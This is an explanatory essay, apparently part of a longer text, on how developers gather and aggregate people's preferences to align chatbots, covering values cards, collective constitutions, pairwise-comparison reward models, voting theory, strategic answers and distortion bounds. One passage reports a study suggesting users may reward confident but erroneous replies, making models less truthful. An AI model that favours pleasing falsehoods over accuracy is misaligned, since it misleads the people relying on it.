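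The method starts from a specific prompt, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering her and records the result on a "values card". Instead of the label "pro-choice", a card might contain the criterion that the reply encourages her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda. Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that context. These judgments link the cards into a graph, and the values that people judge wisest are meant to guide the model.

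Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive prompts. They report that 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

The trial gives some evidence that people would accept such a process. It gives weaker evidence that the winning values are wiser, because there is no independent measure of wisdom to check the votes against. The interviewing chatbot may also influence what people say they value. The definition of a value excludes slogans and instrumental aims before aggregation begins, and somebody still has to combine the votes that compare the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future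 work, and they say the method isn't well suited to conflicts where one side must lose. Edelman and colleagues describe the wider approach as "still mostly theoretical".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have stakeholders negotiate standards for each kind of system. People with different goals may be able to agree on what an assistant must not do, even if they could never agree on how to compare their welfare. Where agreement fails, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree on, or letting people run separate systems when those systems do little harm to others.

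*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) replies that even a fair negotiation may endorse unacceptable values if the parties hold them. It calls for an objective minimum standard that no negotiation can override, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of actual preferences. Such a standard would stop a prejudiced majority from bargaining away a minority's safety. But somebody has to write it, so Baum and Slavkovik's argument applies to it too. People could easily agree to ban helping with torture, but those who disagree about abortion will also disagree about whether the standard should cover it.

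## Asking stakeholders and combining their answers

A minimum standard, a vote on premises and a set of values cards all start from people's answers. Before a developer can combine answers, she must decide who has standing, whom to ask, what to ask them and what form their answers can take. Each decision limits the later ones. For example, if she doesn't ask how strongly people feel, no aggregation rule can account for the strength of their feelings.

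### Who has standing

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, also define stakeholders broadly, including the general public. They exclude the company that controls the system because it already decides what the system does. One of their examples is a chatbot that advises school students on what to study at university. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want it to promote their own agenda. The students have no listed preferences and appear only as the people who type the questions. The example is only an illustration, but a real list of organised interests could easily leave out the people with the most at stake.

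A developer can reach users through the product. People who are affected but don't use it, such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects, are harder to find, and a survey inside the product would miss them. Older children can answer simple questions, but toddlers, animals and future people need somebody to speak for them.

The developer could appoint advocates for these groups, but advocates can disagree. Suppose a school's chatbot learns that a fourteen-year-old has been skipping lessons, and the school has to decide whether the chatbot should tell his parents. A parents' group and a children's charity could both claim to speak for him and give opposite answers. Unlike the boy, people who haven't been born yet can't object to what their advocates say.

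Another approach is to ask ordinary respondents to consider children or future people when they answer. But this collects external preferences, which Dworkin would exclude. The developer could also protect these groups with a fixed limit on what the system may do, which wouldn't require guessing how they would vote.

Bachmann and colleagues add that some stakeholders may deserve more weight than others, and that the weights may need to change between stages of development. They want a democratic process to set the weights, such as a council with expert advisers, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override the public. But somebody has to choose the council, and that choice can't be left to the process itself, as Baum argued about standing.

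### Samples and representatives

A random sample of 1,000 people will usually estimate a share near 50 percent to within about 3 percentage points. But a group that makes up 2 percent of the population would contribute only about 20 people, so the margin for that group alone is about 22 points. Both margins account for chance in who is sampled, but not for differences between people who join online studies and people who don't. Weighting some people's answers more heavily can correct only for differences the developer has measured.

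The developer can consult a few people in more depth instead of a large sample. Citizens' assemblies bring together a varied group to learn about an issue and discuss it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that such assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public on technical questions. A consumer organisation can probably follow an argument about training data better than a random citizen. But it may have its own priorities, and people without an organisation would have nobody to represent them.

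### Questions and forms of answer

The developer can ask stakeholders about principles or about cases. "Should a chatbot give political opinions?" is a question about a principle. The answers apply widely, but two people who both say no may have different things in mind. If she shows stakeholders actual chatbot replies, they will know what they are judging. But then she has to infer a general rule from their judgments, and her choice of cases determines which disagreements she discovers.

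She also has to choose a form of answer. The table compares five forms for a respondent who is judging four chatbot replies.

| Form of answer | What it tells the rule | What it leaves out | Effort for the respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two replies she prefers | The other five pairs, and how strongly she feels | One quick decision |
| Approval | Which replies she finds acceptable | Her order among the acceptable ones | Four yes-or-no decisions |
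| Ranking | Her preference in all six pairs | The size of the gaps, and whether any reply is acceptable | Up to five comparisons |
| Rating | Her order, and the gaps on her own scale | Whether her 7 means the same as someone else's 7 | Four scores on a consistent scale |
| Free text | Reasons, conditions and ideas that nobody offered her | Anything she doesn't think to mention | Several minutes of writing |

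The effort of ranking grows quickly with the number of replies. Ten replies form 45 pairs, and even an efficient sorting method may take 22 comparisons. A tired respondent may start ordering the last few at random, and the rule will treat this part of her ranking like the rest.

Free text also makes more work for the developer, because somebody has to interpret it before any rule can combine it. The other forms are easier to combine, but they restrict people to judging options that somebody else has chosen. With approval votes, a respondent who dislikes all four replies can show it by approving none of them, but she needs free text to explain what she would have liked instead.

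### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM, a research dataset from 2024, shows how much information a few sentences can add. It covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, held conversations with language models and chose between replies. One survey question asked them to imagine instructing a language model how to behave on every task, and to describe the traits it should have in two to five sentences.

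Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mention. Respondents asked for truthfulness most often (49 percent), followed by friendliness (23 percent), and then usefulness and politeness (22 percent each).

Even the 49 percent wanted different things. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or experts, others wanted to see all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. All of them would have ticked a box marked "truthful", but a chatbot that followed the expert consensus on vaccines would satisfy some of them and annoy others.

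Respondents disagreed about other traits. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed views. A single chatbot for everyone has to disappoint one side, but a setting that each user controls might satisfy both. Many people also attached conditions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked", which a person can't express through a single choice between two replies.

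These figures measure what came to mind, which isn't the same as what people want. The average answer was about 40 words, and 85 percent of respondents didn't mention human-like behaviour. They may not care about it, or they may have run out of space. Somebody also had to interpret each answer. When two people independently coded a tenth of the answers, their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, so a different coder could have produced noticeably different totals.

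To compare what people say with what they do, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. They found 12 replies that made factual claims, and nine of those replies contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that users may unknowingly make a model less truthful, even though truthfulness is what they most often request.

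That could well happen, since a confident false answer may look better than a hesitant true one. But two cases are too few to show how often it does, and the paper doesn't report whether those two users had asked for truthfulness. A user's knowledge also matters. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and dismissed correct answers as propaganda.

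PRISM is a dataset, so no rule turned its answers into a decision. A developer who trained a reward model only on the participants' choices would discard everything they wrote. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's totals record whether a person wants or rejects a value but not how strongly, so someone who wants accuracy above all else counts the same as someone who mentions it in passing.

### From answers to rules

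Collective Constitutional AI was a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. Software then grouped the participants by how they had voted, and the organisers looked for statements that had support in every group.

In essence, the rule multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement that appeals to 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, whereas one that appeals to 60 percent of each group scores 0.36. If the first group is four times as large as the second, the first statement has more support overall, 76 percent against 60, but it still ranks lower. The rule therefore protects smaller groups without using anyone's age, race or party.

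Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles and compared it with a model trained on principles the company had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well on language and maths tests. But the list left out statements that divided the groups, so the model learned nothing from the votes on those statements about what to do when people disagree.

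Bachmann and colleagues object that the process offers no formal guarantees. They would treat the choice of principles as an election with several winners, for which social choice theory has well-studied rules. Suppose 60 percent of people support ten principles, the other 40 percent support ten different ones, and the list has room for ten. If the most popular principles win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule gives the majority six and the minority four. Under the multiplication rule, all twenty score zero. The proportional list seems fairest, but it might require a chatbot both to be blunt and to spare people's feelings, and somebody would then have to decide which principle takes priority.

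OpenAI ran a larger exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored a set of criteria and wrote their own. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

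To compare these answers with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then used two methods to look for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In the first, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its ranking closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

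The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI selected the prompts, language models wrote the replies, and the model that applied the Spec had already learned from human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that different prompts or a different model could have given a quite different figure.

OpenAI also kept the final decision. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a third-party news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants had supported allowing more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults.

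OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. They judged single replies, and someone who likes one persuasive message may never have considered how a million of them would affect an election. But in terms of Coyne's three roles, participants provided evidence and had no authority. This makes it hard to accept the claim in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* that exercises like this one help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. OpenAI also concentrated on the views participants shared, left disagreements among them for later research, and didn't show them the final proposals to check that it had understood them.

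### Ratings that become a score

OpenAI's researchers later made further use of the participants' criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had rated six criteria for each prompt on a scale from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things the reply should avoid. They could also add and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. Language models then filtered out unclear and irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

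A reply's score in the full version is the sum of the contributions of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. The researchers calculate each criterion's contribution by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root was meant to give widely rated criteria more weight, but it gives them only slightly more. For example, a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10.

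Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly by average rating. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants on average approved of presenting arguments for and against, but also of taking a clear, one-sided stance. Of these two criteria, the shorter version keeps only the first. It gives all the criteria it keeps equal weight, so the strength of people's ratings affects only which criteria are included.

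The researchers then asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The reply with the higher score won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores ordered about 75 percent of pairs the same way the group did. So the method predicts the average opinion much better than an individual's.

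The short version did as well as the full one on both measures, and Hitzig and colleagues conclude that it keeps most of the signal, which is fair if the goal is to predict what the group prefers. But a small minority has little effect on either measure, so the short version could fail that minority badly and still score well. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. The full version at least lets other people see what the minority wanted.

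### Strategic answers

In the first section's example, a person who rated a reply lower than the others did could pull down the mean, but not the median, by rating it even lower. Raising her rating could only move the median further from what she wants. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based rules for setting numerical limits partly because they restrict this kind of manipulation.

The argument depends on each person liking a result less the further it is from her ideal, which isn't always the case. Suppose three people are choosing how strict a content filter should be, where 0 means no filter. The first two want 0 and 5. The third wants 9 but would rather have no filter than a moderate one. If she answers honestly, the median is 5, the result she likes least of the three. If she says 0 instead, the median is 0, which she prefers to 5.

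The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, accepts every possible profile, doesn't use chance, and allows at least three different options to win. Either such a rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets her favourite among the options that can win, or there is some profile in which somebody can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

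The 23 ballots from the first section show how this can happen. The Borda count gave C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Nine voters ranked B first, C second and A third. If two of them falsely move C to last place, C falls to 23 and A rises to 22, so their favourite, B, wins. But if all nine do this, A wins with 29 points, the result they wanted least. A strategic voter therefore needs some idea of what the others will do.

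Asking for ratings or some other richer kind of answer doesn't solve the problem, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers every form of answer. In any procedure with three or more possible outcomes, no element of chance and no dictator, someone's best answer will sometimes depend on what other people say.

CoVal's scoring rule, for example, would reward exaggeration if people knew about it. If 15 other people have rated a criterion, someone who raises her rating of it from 2 to 10 increases its contribution by 1. If she does the same with a criterion she wrote herself, its contribution rises by 8. There is no evidence that participants exaggerated, but a company that repeated the exercise with a published scoring rule would give them a reason to.

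However, the theorem proves only that opportunities to manipulate exist, not that they are common or that people will find them. It doesn't apply when only two options can win, and under majority rule nobody then gains by voting for the option she likes less. It also doesn't rule out the median when the options lie on a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favorite. Some rules that use chance are possible too. If the decision copies the ranking of a randomly chosen person, for instance, everyone has a reason to be honest, but the result may be one that almost nobody else wants.

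Basic RLHF seems to fall under the two-option exception, because evaluators compare two replies at a time. But each comparison also affects how the reward model scores many other replies. An evaluator who wants future replies to be shorter might therefore vote against a long reply even if she thinks it is the better of the two. Paid evaluators usually have little reason to do this, since they follow guidelines and the result may never affect them. Campaigners who answer a public survey about political content have much more reason to vote this way.

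The theorem also doesn't cover every way of gaming a survey. A campaign could recruit a thousand supporters who all answer honestly, or one person could open a thousand accounts. Anonymity makes the second problem worse, because a rule that ignores who cast each ballot counts one person's many ballots as if they came from different people. The developer has to check identities before aggregation, which means collecting personal information that the rule won't use.

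### Asking at every stage of development

The exercises so far mostly asked people about a chatbot's replies, which come after a company has decided to build the system, chosen its data and trained a model. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose consulting stakeholders at each stage, and they match the decisions at each one with voting problems that theorists have already studied.

| Stage | What stakeholders could decide | How to combine their answers |
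|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Which tests the system must pass, and with what scores | An election with several winners for the tests, and a median for each score |
| Training data | Which mix of sources to use, and which types of data to exclude | Rules that divide a fixed total between types of data |
| Labelling | Which label fits each example | A vote for one label, or a record of how opinions were spread |
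| Architecture | How to trade accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation | A vote between workable designs, or a veto on unacceptable ones |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles the model should follow | An election with several winners |
| Use after release | Which outside sources the system should consult | General principles, since a vote on every reply would take too long |

Authorisation is probably the most important stage, because people who object to a system altogether can't express that by comparing its replies. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people could make their consent conditional. Before anyone builds software to screen job applications, for example, people might set a limit on its bias. The company would have to meet that limit before releasing the software, and a second vote could settle any dispute about whether it had. There is no established method yet for choosing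 the tests and the required scores together.

They also suggest ways to check whether a finished system responds to what stakeholders have said. The tester runs it on the same request with and without one person's stated preferences. If she would prefer the reply made without them, taking part has harmed her, and the tester can count how often this happens. A similar test compares the system's normal reply with the reply it gives when it ignores everybody. If all stakeholders prefer the second, something has clearly gone wrong. Anonymity, which requires treating all stakeholders equally, is a poor test on its own because a system that ignores everyone passes it.

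Bachmann and colleagues propose the framework but haven't tried it on a real system. They leave open how to identify the stakeholders at each stage. Few members of the public will have a view about model architecture, though they may care about its effects, such as energy use. Developers could choose an architecture to reflect a public preference for lower energy use, but they would have considerable room to decide what the public meant.

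### Do the people who lose accept the result?

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept a result they didn't want. Fulay and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to accept such a result when they are shown who disagreed with them and why. They recruited 181 American crowdworkers to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour, and assigned them to an AI interview, a display of interviewees' views, both or neither. Those interviewed first spent about 45 minutes describing their experiences and opinions to the AI. The display placed interviewees according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support each proposal, and let users hear recordings of them.

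Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. The display raised people's trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, a less certain result (p = 0.06). Support for the policies themselves barely changed, so the display seems to have made people more accepting of the decision without persuading them it was right.

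The interview made people feel more heard but weakened the display's effect. Among interviewed people, the estimates imply that the display increased trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so reacted worse to losing. This may also apply to exercises like OpenAI's, whose participants put real effort into their answers. The comparison also favored the display, because people who had neither the interview nor the display saw almost nothing except the result.

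Fulay and colleagues had staged the outcomes by choosing which interviewees each person saw, so that average support would match the announced decision. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a group that opposed it, and opponents saw a group that supported it. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but the display increased trust in majorities that the researchers had arranged. A company could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made, so participants' trust is poor evidence that their answers affected the result.

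## What pairwise comparisons reveal and what they hide

Even a company that acts on people's answers can learn only what the answer format records. Most feedback for training chatbots comes as choices between two replies. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

In the model, every reply has a score, and the chance that a person chooses one reply over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the first reply's score is higher by g, the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent. Beyond that the curve is almost flat, so doubling the gap to 10 adds less than one percentage point.

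In training, the developer adjusts the scores to minimise the loss, a measure of how badly the scores explain the recorded choices. Each choice adds log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) to the loss, where g is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. A choice adds 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 lower.

### A Borda count in disguise

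*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows how this procedure relates to the Borda count in an ideal case, where the developer knows what share of people prefers each reply in every pair and can give each reply any score. The fitted scores then rank the replies in the same order as their Borda scores. A reply's Borda score here is its chance of beating a randomly drawn reply, which gives the same order as counting points if all pairs are equally common.

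When the loss is as small as possible, changing any one score slightly can't reduce it. By calculus, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must then equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted average always rises with the reply's own score, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

If we set A's score to 0, the best fit to the 23 ballots from the first section gives B a score of about 0.23 and C about 0.29.

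| Contest | Actual votes | Votes predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 11 | 10.2 to 12.8 |
| B against C | 13 to 10 | 11.2 to 11.8 |
| C against A | 15 to 8 | 13.2 to 9.8 |

The predicted votes add up to 20 for A, 24 for B and 25 for C, as in the Borda count. But the scores predict the wrong winner in two of the three contests, because no list of scores can reproduce a cycle.

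The Borda count favours replies that are broadly acceptable. Suppose 51 of 100 evaluators rank a blunt reply first, a balanced one second and a gentle one third. The other 49 rank the balanced reply first, the gentle one second and the blunt one third. The blunt reply beats each of the others by 51 to 49, but the balanced reply has the highest Borda score, with 149 points against 102 for the blunt reply and 49 for the gentle one.

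Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that this favours bland replies over distinctive ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the 51 would lose by getting the balanced reply and how much the 49 would lose by getting the blunt one. Their choices don't reveal the size of either loss.

Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. This removes the size of each majority from the informational basis. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then follows a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. The blunt reply wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

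### Near-duplicate replies

Because the Borda count violates independence, adding near-copies of a reply can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of C to the 23 ballots, and voters like the two versions equally, so each gets half the votes against the other. B now has 11 votes against A and 13 against each version of C, or 37 in total. C has 15 against A, 10 against B and 11.5 against its paraphrase, or 36.5 in total. B therefore overtakes C, although no voter's ranking of A, B and C has changed.

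This problem arises naturally because language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. Exact copies are easy to delete, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others. The weight of a reply is the share of all possible replies that are closer to it than to any other reply in the set. If the two versions of C split the weight of the original, C returns to first place.

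This works only relative to the measure of similarity somebody chooses. A measure based mainly on wording would treat two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" as near-duplicates.

### Scores that overrule everyone

If every evaluator prefers one reply to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred reply higher, and so does the Bradley-Terry model when each reply's score can be set independently. But a real reward model also has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. This means the scores of different replies can't be set independently.

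*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons can fail some of the most basic conditions in social choice theory. The paper studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. Under the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of alternatives, the best-fitting model can rank one reply above another even when every evaluator prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a linear model could have reproduced the majority's whole ranking in the 2024 paper's example, but the fitting procedure doesn't choose that model.

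*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a case that needs only one evaluator. To put numbers on it, suppose a reward model uses two features, detail and warmth, and the evaluator cares twice as much about warmth as about detail.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Value to the evaluator (half of detail plus warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|
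| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The evaluator ranks reply a first, c second and b third. Suppose the developer fixes the overall size of the weights, so more weight on one feature means less on the other. Putting nearly all the weight on detail scores a far above b and c, which greatly reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. It also ranks b slightly above c, but those two replies are so similar that misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss. Weights that matched the evaluator's own would get all three comparisons right and still have a higher total loss.

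With several evaluators, the developer doesn't have to limit the size of the weights. When people disagree, large weights increase the loss on the judgments the model contradicts, so the fitting procedure keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences then influence the weights most, and the model can misrank a pair that everyone ranks the same way if the difference between the two options is small.

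Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with a more flexible model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They also treat written principles as voters, which makes agreement more common. A model trained on judgments of helpfulness and toxicity could then score one reply above another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

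Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changing the data. A linear model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every combination of feature differences evenly and all the differences are equally large. If their sizes vary, the model may fail to respect those preferences. Even with ideal data, its ranking may differ from the majority's when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51 percent of voters care only about detail and 49 percent only about warmth, following the majority on every comparison means ignoring warmth completely.

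*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting method, and reports fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than with the linear Bradley-Terry model on both synthetic and real data. The impossibility results show that a developer can't assume her reward model has the properties of the voting rule it resembles. Because they rely on specially built examples, they don't show how often deployed reward models contradict a preference that everyone shares.

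### The same win rate from different populations

A more basic problem remains even if the reward model fits the win rates perfectly. Suppose each person has private scores for replies y and z and chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Population | Share of people | Score for y minus score for z | Chance of choosing y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.164 | 54.1% |
| Second, larger group | 90% | 0.405 | 60% |
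| Second, smaller group | 10% | −4.595 | 1% |

In the second population, y's overall win rate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1 = 54.1 percent, the same as in the first. But the average gap is 0.164 in the first population and −0.095 in the second, so if the scores measure welfare, y has the higher total in the first and z in the second. If each person answers only once, the developer cannot tell which population she is dealing with, however many people answer.

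The flattening of the curve causes the problem. The smaller group's gap is about eleven times as large as the larger group's, but it moves its members' chance of choosing y only about five times as far from 50 percent. Halpern and colleagues note that such cases arise unless the chance of choosing a reply rises in a straight line with the gap. The information is missing even if we can compare the size of one person's gap with another's, as the example assumes.

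### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion measures how badly a rule can do because of missing information. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare under the rule. A distortion of 3 means that average welfare may be only a third of what it could have been.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the distortion of several ways to train chatbots. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is the difference in utility multiplied by β, which measures how consistently people choose. They also assume that each person makes only one comparison but that the number of people is unlimited. The table applies their formulas to three values of β.

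| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The third column is β/2 × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ), and the last column is its square. When β is large, the distortion of standard reward learning is at least about β, which is twice the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee.

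The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistency reveals how strongly people feel. If someone picks reply y over reply z 60 percent of the time, her preference is probably mild. If everyone always picked the reply they liked better, a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

An example shows why no rule can do better. Let β be 5, and suppose 20 percent of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value a at 0 and each of the other options at 0.1. Nearly everyone in the small group chooses a. So do 38 percent of the large group, because their preference against it is mild. Overall, a wins almost half the time against every other option. The other options also tie with each other, so every comparison is close to a coin toss and no rule can find a except by luck. Yet a's average utility is 0.2, while that of each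 other option is 0.08.

All these figures assume that training can move the chatbot as far as the reward requires. In practice, developers limit how far it can move from the model they started with. Gölz and colleagues show that, under such a limit, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β.

Their construction has three replies, a, b and c, and sets β to 10. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in a thousand values b at 1 and a and c at 0. Suppose evaluators see c more than about 1,100 times as often as either a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose, but the few people who value b give it slightly more wins, so b gets the higher score. If the original model almost never produces c and training can't change that, the choice is effectively between a and b. Standard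 training picks b, whose average utility is about a hundredth of a's.

This extreme case depends on evaluators seeing a very different mix of replies from the one the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether anything so bad can happen when the two mixes match. Developers should therefore ask people to compare the replies they will actually choose between.

### A lottery that never loses on average

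The lowest distortion in the table is achievable. Gölz and colleagues prove that a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, attains it exactly. The rule works as follows:

1. For each pair of options, calculate the winner's margin of victory.
2. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option. The player whose option wins the head-to-head contest receives the margin from the other.
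3. Let the players choose at random, with any probabilities they like.
4. Find probabilities that don't lose on average against anything the opponent could do, and use them to pick the winning option.

On the 23 ballots, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The rule picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Suppose two players each name an option, and the player whose option wins the pairwise vote gains the margin while the other loses it. Against an opponent who always names A, a player using these probabilities loses 1 with probability 7/11 and gains 7 with probability 1/11, so she breaks even on average. The same is true against an opponent who always names B or always names C.

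Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains the chatbot without a reward model, so that, on average, people prefer its replies to those of any other model that stays equally close to the original at least half the time. In practice, the chatbot trains against opponents built from its own earlier versions. Gölz and colleagues show that this method keeps the lowest possible distortion even when the developer limits how much training can change the model.

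The proof compares the lottery with the policy that gives the highest average welfare. That policy is one of the possible opponents, so the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with it. With β at 5, a policy that gave people more than 2.53 times the lottery's average welfare would have to win more than half of its comparisons with the lottery, because the Bradley-Terry curve bends only so far from a straight line. So no permitted policy can give more than 2.53 times the lottery's average welfare.

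This is a good argument for the rule if the developer wants a guarantee against the worst case, but it doesn't show that the rule usually does better than the Borda count. Roberts argues that the Borda count maximises expected welfare when we know nothing about how strongly people prefer each option to the one they rank below it. That argument is about the average case, so both results can be true.

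The guarantee also doesn't cover how welfare is distributed. In the example with 51 and 49 evaluators, the blunt reply beats both other replies, so a maximal lottery picks it every time and 49 people always get their last choice. Exact copies of an option don't change the result for the other options, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can.

### What a second answer from the same person adds

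Developers often don't record which evaluator made which choice. They may not need this record to estimate win rates, but leaving it out can hide whether people disagree at all. Suppose 100 people each compare a blunt reply with a gentle one on two questions. In one population, nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. In another, half always want blunt replies and half always want gentle ones. Both populations would give each style a win rate of about 50%, so developers could tell them apart only by checking whether each person chose the same style both times.

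| Answers to the two questions | Everyone indifferent (expected number) | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, blunt | 25 | 50 |
| Blunt, gentle | 25 | 0 |
| Gentle, blunt | 25 | 0 |
| Gentle, gentle | 25 | 50 |

Both populations produce about 100 votes for blunt replies and 100 for gentle ones. The developer can easily tell the populations apart if she knows which answers came from the same person, but she can't otherwise.

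An even vote can reflect indifference or division, and the difference matters for any rule whose result depends on how welfare is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are the same, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first reply higher. To apply such a rule, the developer has to know which of the two an even vote reflects.

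A later paper, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), proves a much more general result. It describes each reply by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features. A person's utility from a reply is the weighted sum of its features. The developer can ask about any combination of feature differences, and she can ask as many people as she needs.

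In their model, one comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and therefore the reply with the highest total welfare. Each person accepts half of all possible feature differences, and the average of the differences she accepts points in the same direction as her weights. If the developer asks a different person about each difference, the errors cancel and the overall average gives the population's average weights.

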